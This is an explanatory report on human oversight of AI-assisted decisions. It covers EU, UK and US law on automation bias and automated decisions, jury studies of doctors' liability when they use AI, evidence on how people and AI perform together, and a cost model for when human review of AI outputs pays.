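Managers can also choose tools that their staff don't want. One law firm in Anthropic's interviews built automated tools centrally, but the staff they were meant for hardly used them. In a survey, this firm would probably count as having adopted AI. If the tools didn't fit their work, the staff were right to ignore them, even though they might look resistant to change.

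### How much could the UK gain?

The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* (2026) estimates that closing the UK's "AI ambition gap", the difference between what AI could do for businesses and what it delivers, could add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Over ten years, that would make productivity about 5% to 7% higher than it would otherwise be. Bytes Technology Group, a British technology company, commissioned the research and has an interest in a high estimate.

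The Institute's estimate comes to about 1.5% to 2.1% over three years, which is not absurdly high compared with the 1.4% that executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study expect from AI in their own firms. But the executives were forecasting what will happen, while the Institute was estimating what could happen if businesses used AI much better.

Any such estimate depends heavily on how much of the time saved on individual tasks translates into savings for the whole business. If AI could cut the cost of a quarter of all work by 25%, the total saving would be about 6%, or roughly 0.6 percentage points a year over ten years. If half of that saving were lost because other steps held up the work, the gain would be only 0.3 points a year.

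The Institute's examples suggest that such losses can be large. Developers with AI coding tools write more than three times as much code but release only 30% more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it. Only one in four organisations has changed how it works to make the most of AI. The researchers conclude that businesses need to redesign whole workflows, a finding that suits a technology company less than advice to buy more software would.

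For some businesses, that redesign would cost more than it brought in. The 0.5 to 0.7 points are therefore better read as an estimate of what is possible than as a measure of current under-use. A company with many branches could measure under-use better by giving every branch the same AI tools, redesigning the work in a random half of them, and comparing the two halves' results after subtracting the cost of the redesign.

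## What do law and liability demand, and do they push both ways?

An organisation that uses AI for important decisions may have to show that people supervise it. Most of the legal rules target over-reliance. The pressure to use AI comes mainly from government policy and, less obviously, from the way jurors judge someone who ignored a machine's warning.

### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and lending. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware of the possible tendency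 of automatically relying or over-relying" on it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the loan officer's case, the software company must explain the model's weaknesses and make it possible for her to reject its advice, while the lender must train her and give her the authority to reject it. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case, although "support" could reasonably include enough time to read the file.

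The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the law for making the provider responsible for ensuring that people are aware of automation bias, because much of the bias comes from working conditions that only the deployer controls. They also question whether the law should require awareness or tackle the risk of bias directly. The experiments on warnings support their doubt, since people who knew that an AI could be wrong still made more errors than people who worked without it.

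Awareness is also difficult to inspect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle this kind of requirement. An inspector could ask for training certificates, which are easy to check but show little about what reviewers do. The inspector could instead test reviewers with planted errors, but the Act sets no pass mark.

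Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate. Article 26 bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects for someone solely because of a match from recorded footage.

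None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them when it amended the Act in July. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The amendments also weakened the duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that staff know enough about AI. Organisations now only have to support staff in learning about it.

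### When a score counts as the decision

Until then, the EU's main protection against unchecked decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

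The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because a lender could have an employee click "decline" after a computer has in effect decided. The EU's Court of Justice made this loophole harder to use in the SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her a score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the details secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

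The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was poor. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have done so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person does not object.

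Under the ruling, Article 22 applies whether a lender relies on a score too much or trusts it with good reason. This makes sense because the applicant needs an explanation in both cases. But a lender that tried to avoid the rule by telling its officers to override more scores could make its decisions worse. It would do better to keep using the accurate score and offer applicants an explanation and a real review.

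Article 22 might still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments that included a new version of the article. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next.

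### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

UK law now gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions openly, but makes it harder to pretend that a person made them. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement". *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The safeguards are similar to those in the GDPR. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

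The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applied the test to recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. Most of the employers it dealt with thought their software only supported decisions, because a manager chose who went through to the next stage. But the ICO often found evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the responses of low-scoring candidates.

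In the ICO's example, software marks each candidate green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button. One recruitment round can therefore contain both human and automated decisions, depending on how much attention each candidate received.

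The employer can either give every candidate meaningful attention or admit that it automates some rejections and provide the safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the software marks 700 of them red. Reading each red application for three minutes would take 35 hours. If the employer automates those rejections and 5% of the rejected candidates ask for a 15-minute review, the 35 reviews would take less than nine hours.

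The second option is cheaper and more honest than a cursory check, but it helps only the candidates who ask for a review. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. If the software wrongly rejects 70 of the 700 and the same 5% of them ask for a review, only three or four could get the mistake corrected. The employer would have to read a random sample of the other rejections to find other mistakes.

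What counts as "meaningful" involvement may become clearer. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, with the consultation ending on 29 May according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). The Act also lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of involvement count.

### US agencies told to use more AI

In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to speed up their use of AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes each agency's chief AI officer as a "change agent" and an advocate for AI. The 24 largest agencies had 180 days to publish a strategy that identified what was holding back adoption, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

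The same memorandum sets safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which it defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system or obtain a waiver. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the agency must disclose any waiver publicly.

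A system can be high-impact under M-25-21 even if a person oversees each decision. This avoids a gap in Article 22, which stops applying once a person is sufficiently involved. For example, an American benefits agency could not skip testing a fraud model on the grounds that a clerk approves its findings.

M-25-21 appears to be still in force. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) used the memo's definition of high-impact AI and required agencies to report every such use individually, although they could report ordinary commercial software in bulk. Agencies had until April 2026 to make their high-impact systems comply. Neither fact rules out a later change.

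The memorandum binds federal agencies but not private companies, and it pushes agencies to adopt AI less strongly than a legal right would. A claimant who receives a wrongful debt notice can challenge it, but someone who waited longer for help because an agency lacked better software usually has no decision to challenge.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Liability can give individual reviewers a stronger reason to follow AI. In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor's care was worse than a reasonable doctor's, and a jury may decide whether it was. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge imaginary cases.

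In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each, an AI recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly if she had accepted it. Rejecting a recommendation for non-standard treatment gave her no similar protection, even though she then provided standard care.

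Participants seemed to give doctors credit both for following the AI and for providing standard care. A doctor worried about lawsuits therefore has a clear reason to follow an AI that recommends standard care. If it recommends something unusual, she can get only one kind of credit, so fear of a lawsuit gives her little reason to prefer either choice. This contradicts the common worry that liability will make doctors reject all unusual advice from AI. But every patient in the experiment came to harm, so the results show how people judge a doctor after a bad outcome, not how likely each choice is to lead to one.

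In *Randomized Study of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told 1,334 American adults about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient.

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
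| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong in 1% of its all-clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists fared worst when they had missed something that the AI flagged. They were little better protected when the AI had missed it too, and the small differences from the cases without AI could be due to chance. Information about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain-bleed case, but its apparent effect in the cancer case was small enough to be due to chance.

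A cautious radiologist would therefore act on a flag even when she thinks it is false. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans that look clear to her, and two of those patients have a bleed. If she dismisses every flag, she misses both bleeds and faces an unsympathetic jury if those patients sue. If she orders another scan for all 100, she catches both, and 98 patients have an unnecessary scan. That may be the right choice for a dangerous bleed, but she has a similar incentive when the condition is less serious and the follow-up test carries risks.

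The incentive is different when she suspects a bleed and the AI finds nothing. If she accepts the all-clear and it is wrong, half of the participants would still side with the patient, so she is safer acting on her suspicion. Fear of liability therefore encourages her to call for more tests whenever either she or the AI sees a problem, which reduces missed diagnoses but increases false alarms.

These results could also affect whether a hospital adopts the AI, because each flag leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses ten bleeds a year. If all ten patients sued and juries decided as the participants did, she would lose about 5.6 cases on average. Now suppose an AI flags eight of the ten. If she acts on five of those flags, she misses three flagged bleeds and two unflagged ones, and loses about 3.2 cases. If she acts on only one, she loses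 about 6.1, more than without the AI. The AI makes her legal position worse only if she ignores nearly all of its correct flags.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and many claims never reach a jury. The participants' answers are therefore better evidence of which facts make a doctor look careless than of how often she would lose a lawsuit. Still, both experiments suggest that departing from an AI's advice can be risky for a doctor even if her decision was reasonable when she made it. A hospital could reduce the pressure to follow the AI by recording how often its flags are false and asking radiologists to note why they dismissed one.

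### Can a legal duty make oversight work?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that many oversight rules make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two problems. First, they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people generally cannot do reliably. Second, the promise of oversight makes a flawed or controversial system look acceptable. An agency can buy such a system, reassure the public that a person has the final say, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

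The first problem leads to the second. If oversight worked, an agency could reasonably use it to justify a system that sometimes makes mistakes. If it doesn't, the rule protects the agency and the vendor more than the public. Requiring "meaningful" oversight does not solve this if no one can oversee the system well under any realistic conditions.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. A benefits agency that wanted clerks to check each fraud alert, for example, would have to test whether clerks with the planned workload catch false alerts, and change or abandon the plan if they do not.

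Reviewers do sometimes catch serious mistakes, as child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did with faulty risk scores. This suggests that a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong. It does not refute Green's proposal, which would allow oversight that an agency had shown to work.

Another reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists several, including treating the people affected with dignity, explaining decisions and taking responsibility for them. Someone whose benefits have stopped may want to tell an official that the computer has confused her with her sister. Even if officials are no more accurate than the computer on average, they can hear information that it never received.

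This is a good defence of the right to appeal in the GDPR and the UK Act. An appeal also gives the reviewer a specific reason to think that a decision may be wrong, which she usually lacks when she approves a batch of recommendations. But the same argument is a weak defence of Article 14, whose stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, because reviewers can be polite or accountable without reducing those risks.

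The other purposes also place demands on the organisation. A reviewer who cannot change the result does not provide a real appeal. It is also unfair to hold her responsible for a decision she had no time to examine. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers should specify what they want the person to do, because the right design depends on the role. A reviewer who has to catch errors may need test cases and a lighter workload, whereas one who hears appeals needs access to new evidence and the authority to reverse the decision.

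Green's proposal could lead to under-use if agencies have to prove that a new system is safe but don't have to examine the process it would replace. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 12% of eligible applicants and an algorithm would wrongly refuse 8%. An approval body that looked only at the 8% might reject the algorithm and leave more people without the money they are owed.

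## Which decisions should go to the machine, to a person, or to both?

To judge an algorithm fairly, an organisation has to compare it with staff working alone and with staff who use the algorithm's advice. Experiments have found that, on average, people with AI advice do better than people alone, but worse than whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Many oversight rules nevertheless assume that having staff use the algorithm's advice is the safest arrangement.

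*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known comparison, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

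People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team found both patterns using the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

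Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, since people could reach 90% on the birds only by choosing well between their own answers and the AI's. If so, staff may be poor at overseeing AI where it outperforms them, which is where organisations most want to use it.

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those, people and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (g = 0.22), but three experiments are too few to rule out chance. The meta-analysis is therefore mainly evidence against having a person review every output, and it provides little evidence on other ways of dividing the work.

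### Newer experiments

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few of them used modern language models. The losses also seemed to be fading, since the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

More recent evidence suggests that the losses persist. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), published by the same researchers in October 2026, covers only generative AI and has 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

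Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples.

Some combinations do succeed. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the model could not answer by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten suitable studies, and doctors using a language model did not always beat the model alone.

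People might also make better decisions with AI if they got feedback on them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants found out the right answers as they went along. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination seemed to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), though that estimate is uncertain. No experiment had assigned feedback at random, so something else may explain the difference. Still, a loan officer who never learns whether her overrides were right has little chance of getting better at them.

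### Four ways to divide the work

An organisation can let the AI decide everything, have a person review every case, have a person review only the cases where the AI is unsure, or have the person and the AI judge each case separately and look again when they disagree. The table applies these arrangements to the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, in which the AI is right 850 times and Reviewer B, working alone, would be right 750 times.

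| Arrangement | Cases a person reads | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 0 | 850 |
| B reviews every case with the AI's advice | 1,000 | 885 |
| B reviews the 300 cases where the AI is least sure | 300 | 889 |
| B and the AI judge separately, and a colleague settles disagreements | 1,000, and 280 of them twice | 884 |

The third row assumes that the 300 uncertain cases contain 120 of the AI's 150 mistakes, and that B is as good at spotting mistakes there as elsewhere. She does slightly better than when she reads every case, because in the other 700 she would correct about 11 mistakes but introduce about 15. If the AI's uncertainty were unrelated to its mistakes, the 300 cases would in effect be a random sample, and the total would be only about 860.

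The last row assumes the colleague is right in 80% of the disagreements. She has to be right in more than 68% for the arrangement to beat the AI alone. Nobody rechecks the 60 cases in which B and the AI make the same mistake.

If the reviewer and the AI judge each case separately, the AI can't influence the reviewer, and the organisation can see what each would have decided. In ScreenTrustCAD, the study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the image went to a joint meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This detected more cancers than the usual process, but it adds work, and the people at the meeting still have to decide whether to believe the AI.

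Withholding the AI's output until clinicians have made their own judgement may also have a drawback. In an analysis of 52 clinical studies, summarised in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgement first. Deciding first can reduce over-reliance, but this result suggests that it sometimes reduces the use of good advice even more.

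### When is a review worth its cost?

Whether a person should review a case depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the AI is wrong.
- c is the cost of a wrong decision.
- r is the cost of a review.
- q is the share of the AI's mistakes that the reviewer corrects.
- d is the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

If the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p, the reviewer corrects the mistake with probability q and saves c. Her corrections are therefore worth pqc per case on average. If the AI is right, she spoils its answer with probability d, so her own mistakes cost (1 − p)dc. A review pays for itself when

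pqc − (1 − p)dc > r

Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of error at which review is worthwhile:

p > (r/c + d) / (q + d)

Suppose a wrong decision costs £500 and a review costs £5. The reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's mistakes and spoils 3% of its right answers. Review then saves money when the AI's chance of being wrong is above (0.01 + 0.03) / (0.6 + 0.03), or about 6.3%. If the chance is 10%, a review prevents £30 of losses on average, causes £13.50 of new ones and costs £5, for a net gain of £11.50. If the chance is 2%, it prevents £6, causes £14.70 and costs £5, so the organisation loses an average of £13.70 per review.

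The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Review pays if the AI's chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 6.3% |
| Reviews are free | 4.8% |
| A wrong decision costs £5,000 | 4.9% |
| The reviewer corrects only 30% of mistakes | 12.1% |
| The reviewer never spoils a right answer | 1.7% |

The reviewer's mistakes matter more here than her salary. Even if reviews were free, they would do more harm than good when the AI's chance of error is below 4.8%. Raising the stakes barely changes this threshold, because it raises the harm from wrongly changing a correct answer as well as the harm from missing an error. A manager who wants a person to check important decisions therefore needs a reviewer who rarely overrides correct advice.

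The threshold changes if the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Suppose an AI clears a patient, and the reviewer can either accept this or order another test. If a missed illness costs £500 and an unnecessary test costs £50, the threshold falls from 6.3% to about 2.2%. It can therefore make sense to check a medical all-clear much more readily than a decision where both mistakes are equally serious.

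A reviewer's q and d can change with the cases she sees. She may correct a larger share of the AI's mistakes if she sees only doubtful cases, or a smaller share if those cases are also hard for people. Her q differs from her RSR, the share of wrong advice she resists when her own first judgement was right, because q also counts the AI's mistakes that she would have made herself. Reviewer B has an RSR of 60% but corrects only 36% of all the AI's mistakes.

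The rule covers only costs that an organisation can estimate, and the law may require a person's involvement even when review doesn't pay.

### When the AI's confidence is wrong

The rule works only if p is accurate. An AI is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in 90% of the cases where its stated confidence is 90%. If the AI is poorly calibrated, the organisation will send the wrong cases to people.

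Suppose an AI estimates a 4% chance of error on each of 10,000 applications. The lender automates them all because 4% is below the 6.3% threshold. If the true chance is 12%, the AI makes 1,200 mistakes instead of the expected 400, and reviewing the applications would have saved the lender £178,000 after paying for the reviewers' time. The organisation has over-relied on the AI, even though no individual has accepted bad advice.

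An AI can also overstate its chance of error. If it reports 10% when the true figure is 3%, the lender reviews all 10,000 applications and loses about £105,500, mostly because its reviewers change correct answers to wrong ones.

A low average error rate can hide the same problem. If the AI is wrong about 3% of 9,000 salaried applicants and 15% of 1,000 self-employed ones, its overall error rate is 4.2%. A person should be checking the self-employed applicants, but a lender that looked only at the average would automate every decision.

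A threshold can also go out of date when the supplier changes the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of an AI that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one gave a 10 to 93.5%. A clinic that uses the score to choose which images get extra attention would have to recheck its threshold after such an update. Both versions gave a 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are found between screening appointments, so a lower score did not rule out cancer.

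### Swedish mammograms: one reader or two

The strongest real-world test of dividing work by risk is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. For a randomly chosen half of the women, an AI first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10.

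The radiologists could see the score, but the software's marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until the radiologists turned them on at the end of their reading. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and its follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

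| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which shows what screening missed. The difference in that rate could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it, and it did.

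Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. With AI, the radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. It is reassuring that most of the extra cancers were invasive and that the number of low-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not rise.

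In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every image, so the AI made no recall decisions alone. It selected which images a second radiologist would also read. Radiologists were told to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that radiologists should have the final say. It shows that the radiologists did not follow the AI blindly, but judging how many of their overrides were right would require knowing how many of the women they did not recall had cancer.

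The researchers showed radiologists the risk score to influence them, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. In terms of the rule, this would lower d where the AI is probably right that there is no cancer and raise q where a cancer is more likely. The trial can't separate this effect from those of the marks and the second reading.

The number of cancers found with AI seems to depend on how a clinic uses it. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist plus AI found only 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists. Those studies used different procedures from MASAI and, in some cases, different software. MASAI used one AI product and one maker's mammography machines, and most of its 16 radiologists were very experienced. A clinic with less experienced staff would need to run its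 own trial before dropping the second radiologist.

### Fact-checking: let the AI decide when it is sure

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested whether AI should decide some cases without a person. Members of the American public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, earned money for right answers and learned the correct answer each time. GPT-4o, which had no web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities by grouping statements with similar scores and calculating what share of each group was true.

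In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. People did better than the AI when it put the chance at 50%, which is no better than a guess. They were right on 62% of those statements. When the AI was fairly sure, they would have been right more often if they had agreed with it.

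The researchers used these results to work out the best division of labour. The AI would decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people would decide the rest. They then tested this and other arrangements on about 2,000 new participants.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
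| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when it is sure, and people decide the rest without its advice | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when it is sure, and people decide the rest with its advice | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI helped, but showing people the AI's probability in the uncertain cases made no significant difference. This makes sense, because a probability close to 50% contains little information. When people had to make every decision, the AI's advice raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. A display with only three levels worked as well as the exact probabilities, which could help an organisation that cannot legally automate.

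People did poorly on the AI's confident cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weigh the AI's advice properly would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment instead gave the AI too little weight, so the same training would not suit both groups.

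Feedback after every answer did not prevent these mistakes. This fits Berger and colleagues' finding that feedback was associated with better results only when the AI also explained its advice.

The experiment is more relevant to routine classification than to expert work, because its participants were amateurs and it treated all mistakes as equally bad. It also used an old model, GPT-4o. In a 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people made every decision with its advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would add only 0.4 percentage points to Sol's accuracy.

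For every 1,000 statements, people would make 139 checks to gain about four more right answers. At £5 a check, each extra right answer would cost about £170, which is worth paying to avoid a £500 mistake but not a £50 one. The estimate assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, which nobody has tested. The gap may also change with better data, because the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and blamed 12 on wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

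### What to record

To apply the rule, an organisation has to know how often its AI is wrong, how often reviewers correct those errors and how often they replace its right answers with wrong ones. Neither an overall override rate nor an acceptance rate shows this. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases with an AI that is wrong in 100 of them, and reviewers in both offices override it 100 times.

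| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides when the AI was wrong | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Overrides when the AI was right | 40 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Overall override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Final decisions that were right | 920 | 820 |

The AI alone gets 900 answers right. North's reviewers raise that number, while South's lower it. The split rates also show both over-reliance and under-use at South, where reviewers accept 90 wrong recommendations and reject 90 right ones.

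To calculate these rates, the organisation has to establish the right answers. Ordinary outcomes reveal only some of the mistakes, so it needs to re-examine a random sample of all its decisions, including those where the reviewer agreed with the AI and those that no person saw. The people who re-examine them should not know what the AI or the first reviewer decided.

The sample of automated decisions can be fairly small. A lender that automates 20,000 decisions a month and re-examines 400 of them should find about 16 mistakes if the AI's error rate is 4% and about 48 if it is 12%. That difference is large enough to notice in the first month. Smaller groups, such as self-employed applicants, need separate samples.

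A second record should contain the judgements reviewers make before seeing the AI's advice, in a random sample of cases. If the sample is one case in 20, an officer who handles 40 cases a day makes two unaided judgements a day, or about 40 a month. The lender can also use these judgements in decisions about adoption, by comparing its staff's unaided accuracy with that of a system it is thinking of buying, or one it already has and rarely uses.

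An organisation can measure q and d more directly by mixing old cases whose outcome is certain in with new ones. Planted errors measure only q, so measuring d also requires test cases in which the AI's advice is right.

These tests need more cases than managers might expect. If reviewers spoil nine of 300 right answers, the estimate of d is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 5.6%. In the £500 example, that would put the threshold for review between about 4% and 10%. An organisation can pool the results of many reviewers to set its threshold, but it should be cautious about judging one person on a few dozen cases.

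Each record should also include the AI's stated confidence and the software version. The organisation can then compare people with the AI at each level of confidence, much as Agarwal and colleagues did. Suppose that in 500 cases where the AI's stated confidence was 95%, it was right 475 times, but the final decisions after human review were right only 455 times. In another 500 cases where its stated confidence was 60%, it was right 300 times and the final decisions were right 370 times. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the organisation should stop reviewing the first group. Reviewing the second group results in 70 fewer mistakes, so at £5 a review it saves money if a mistake costs more than about £36.
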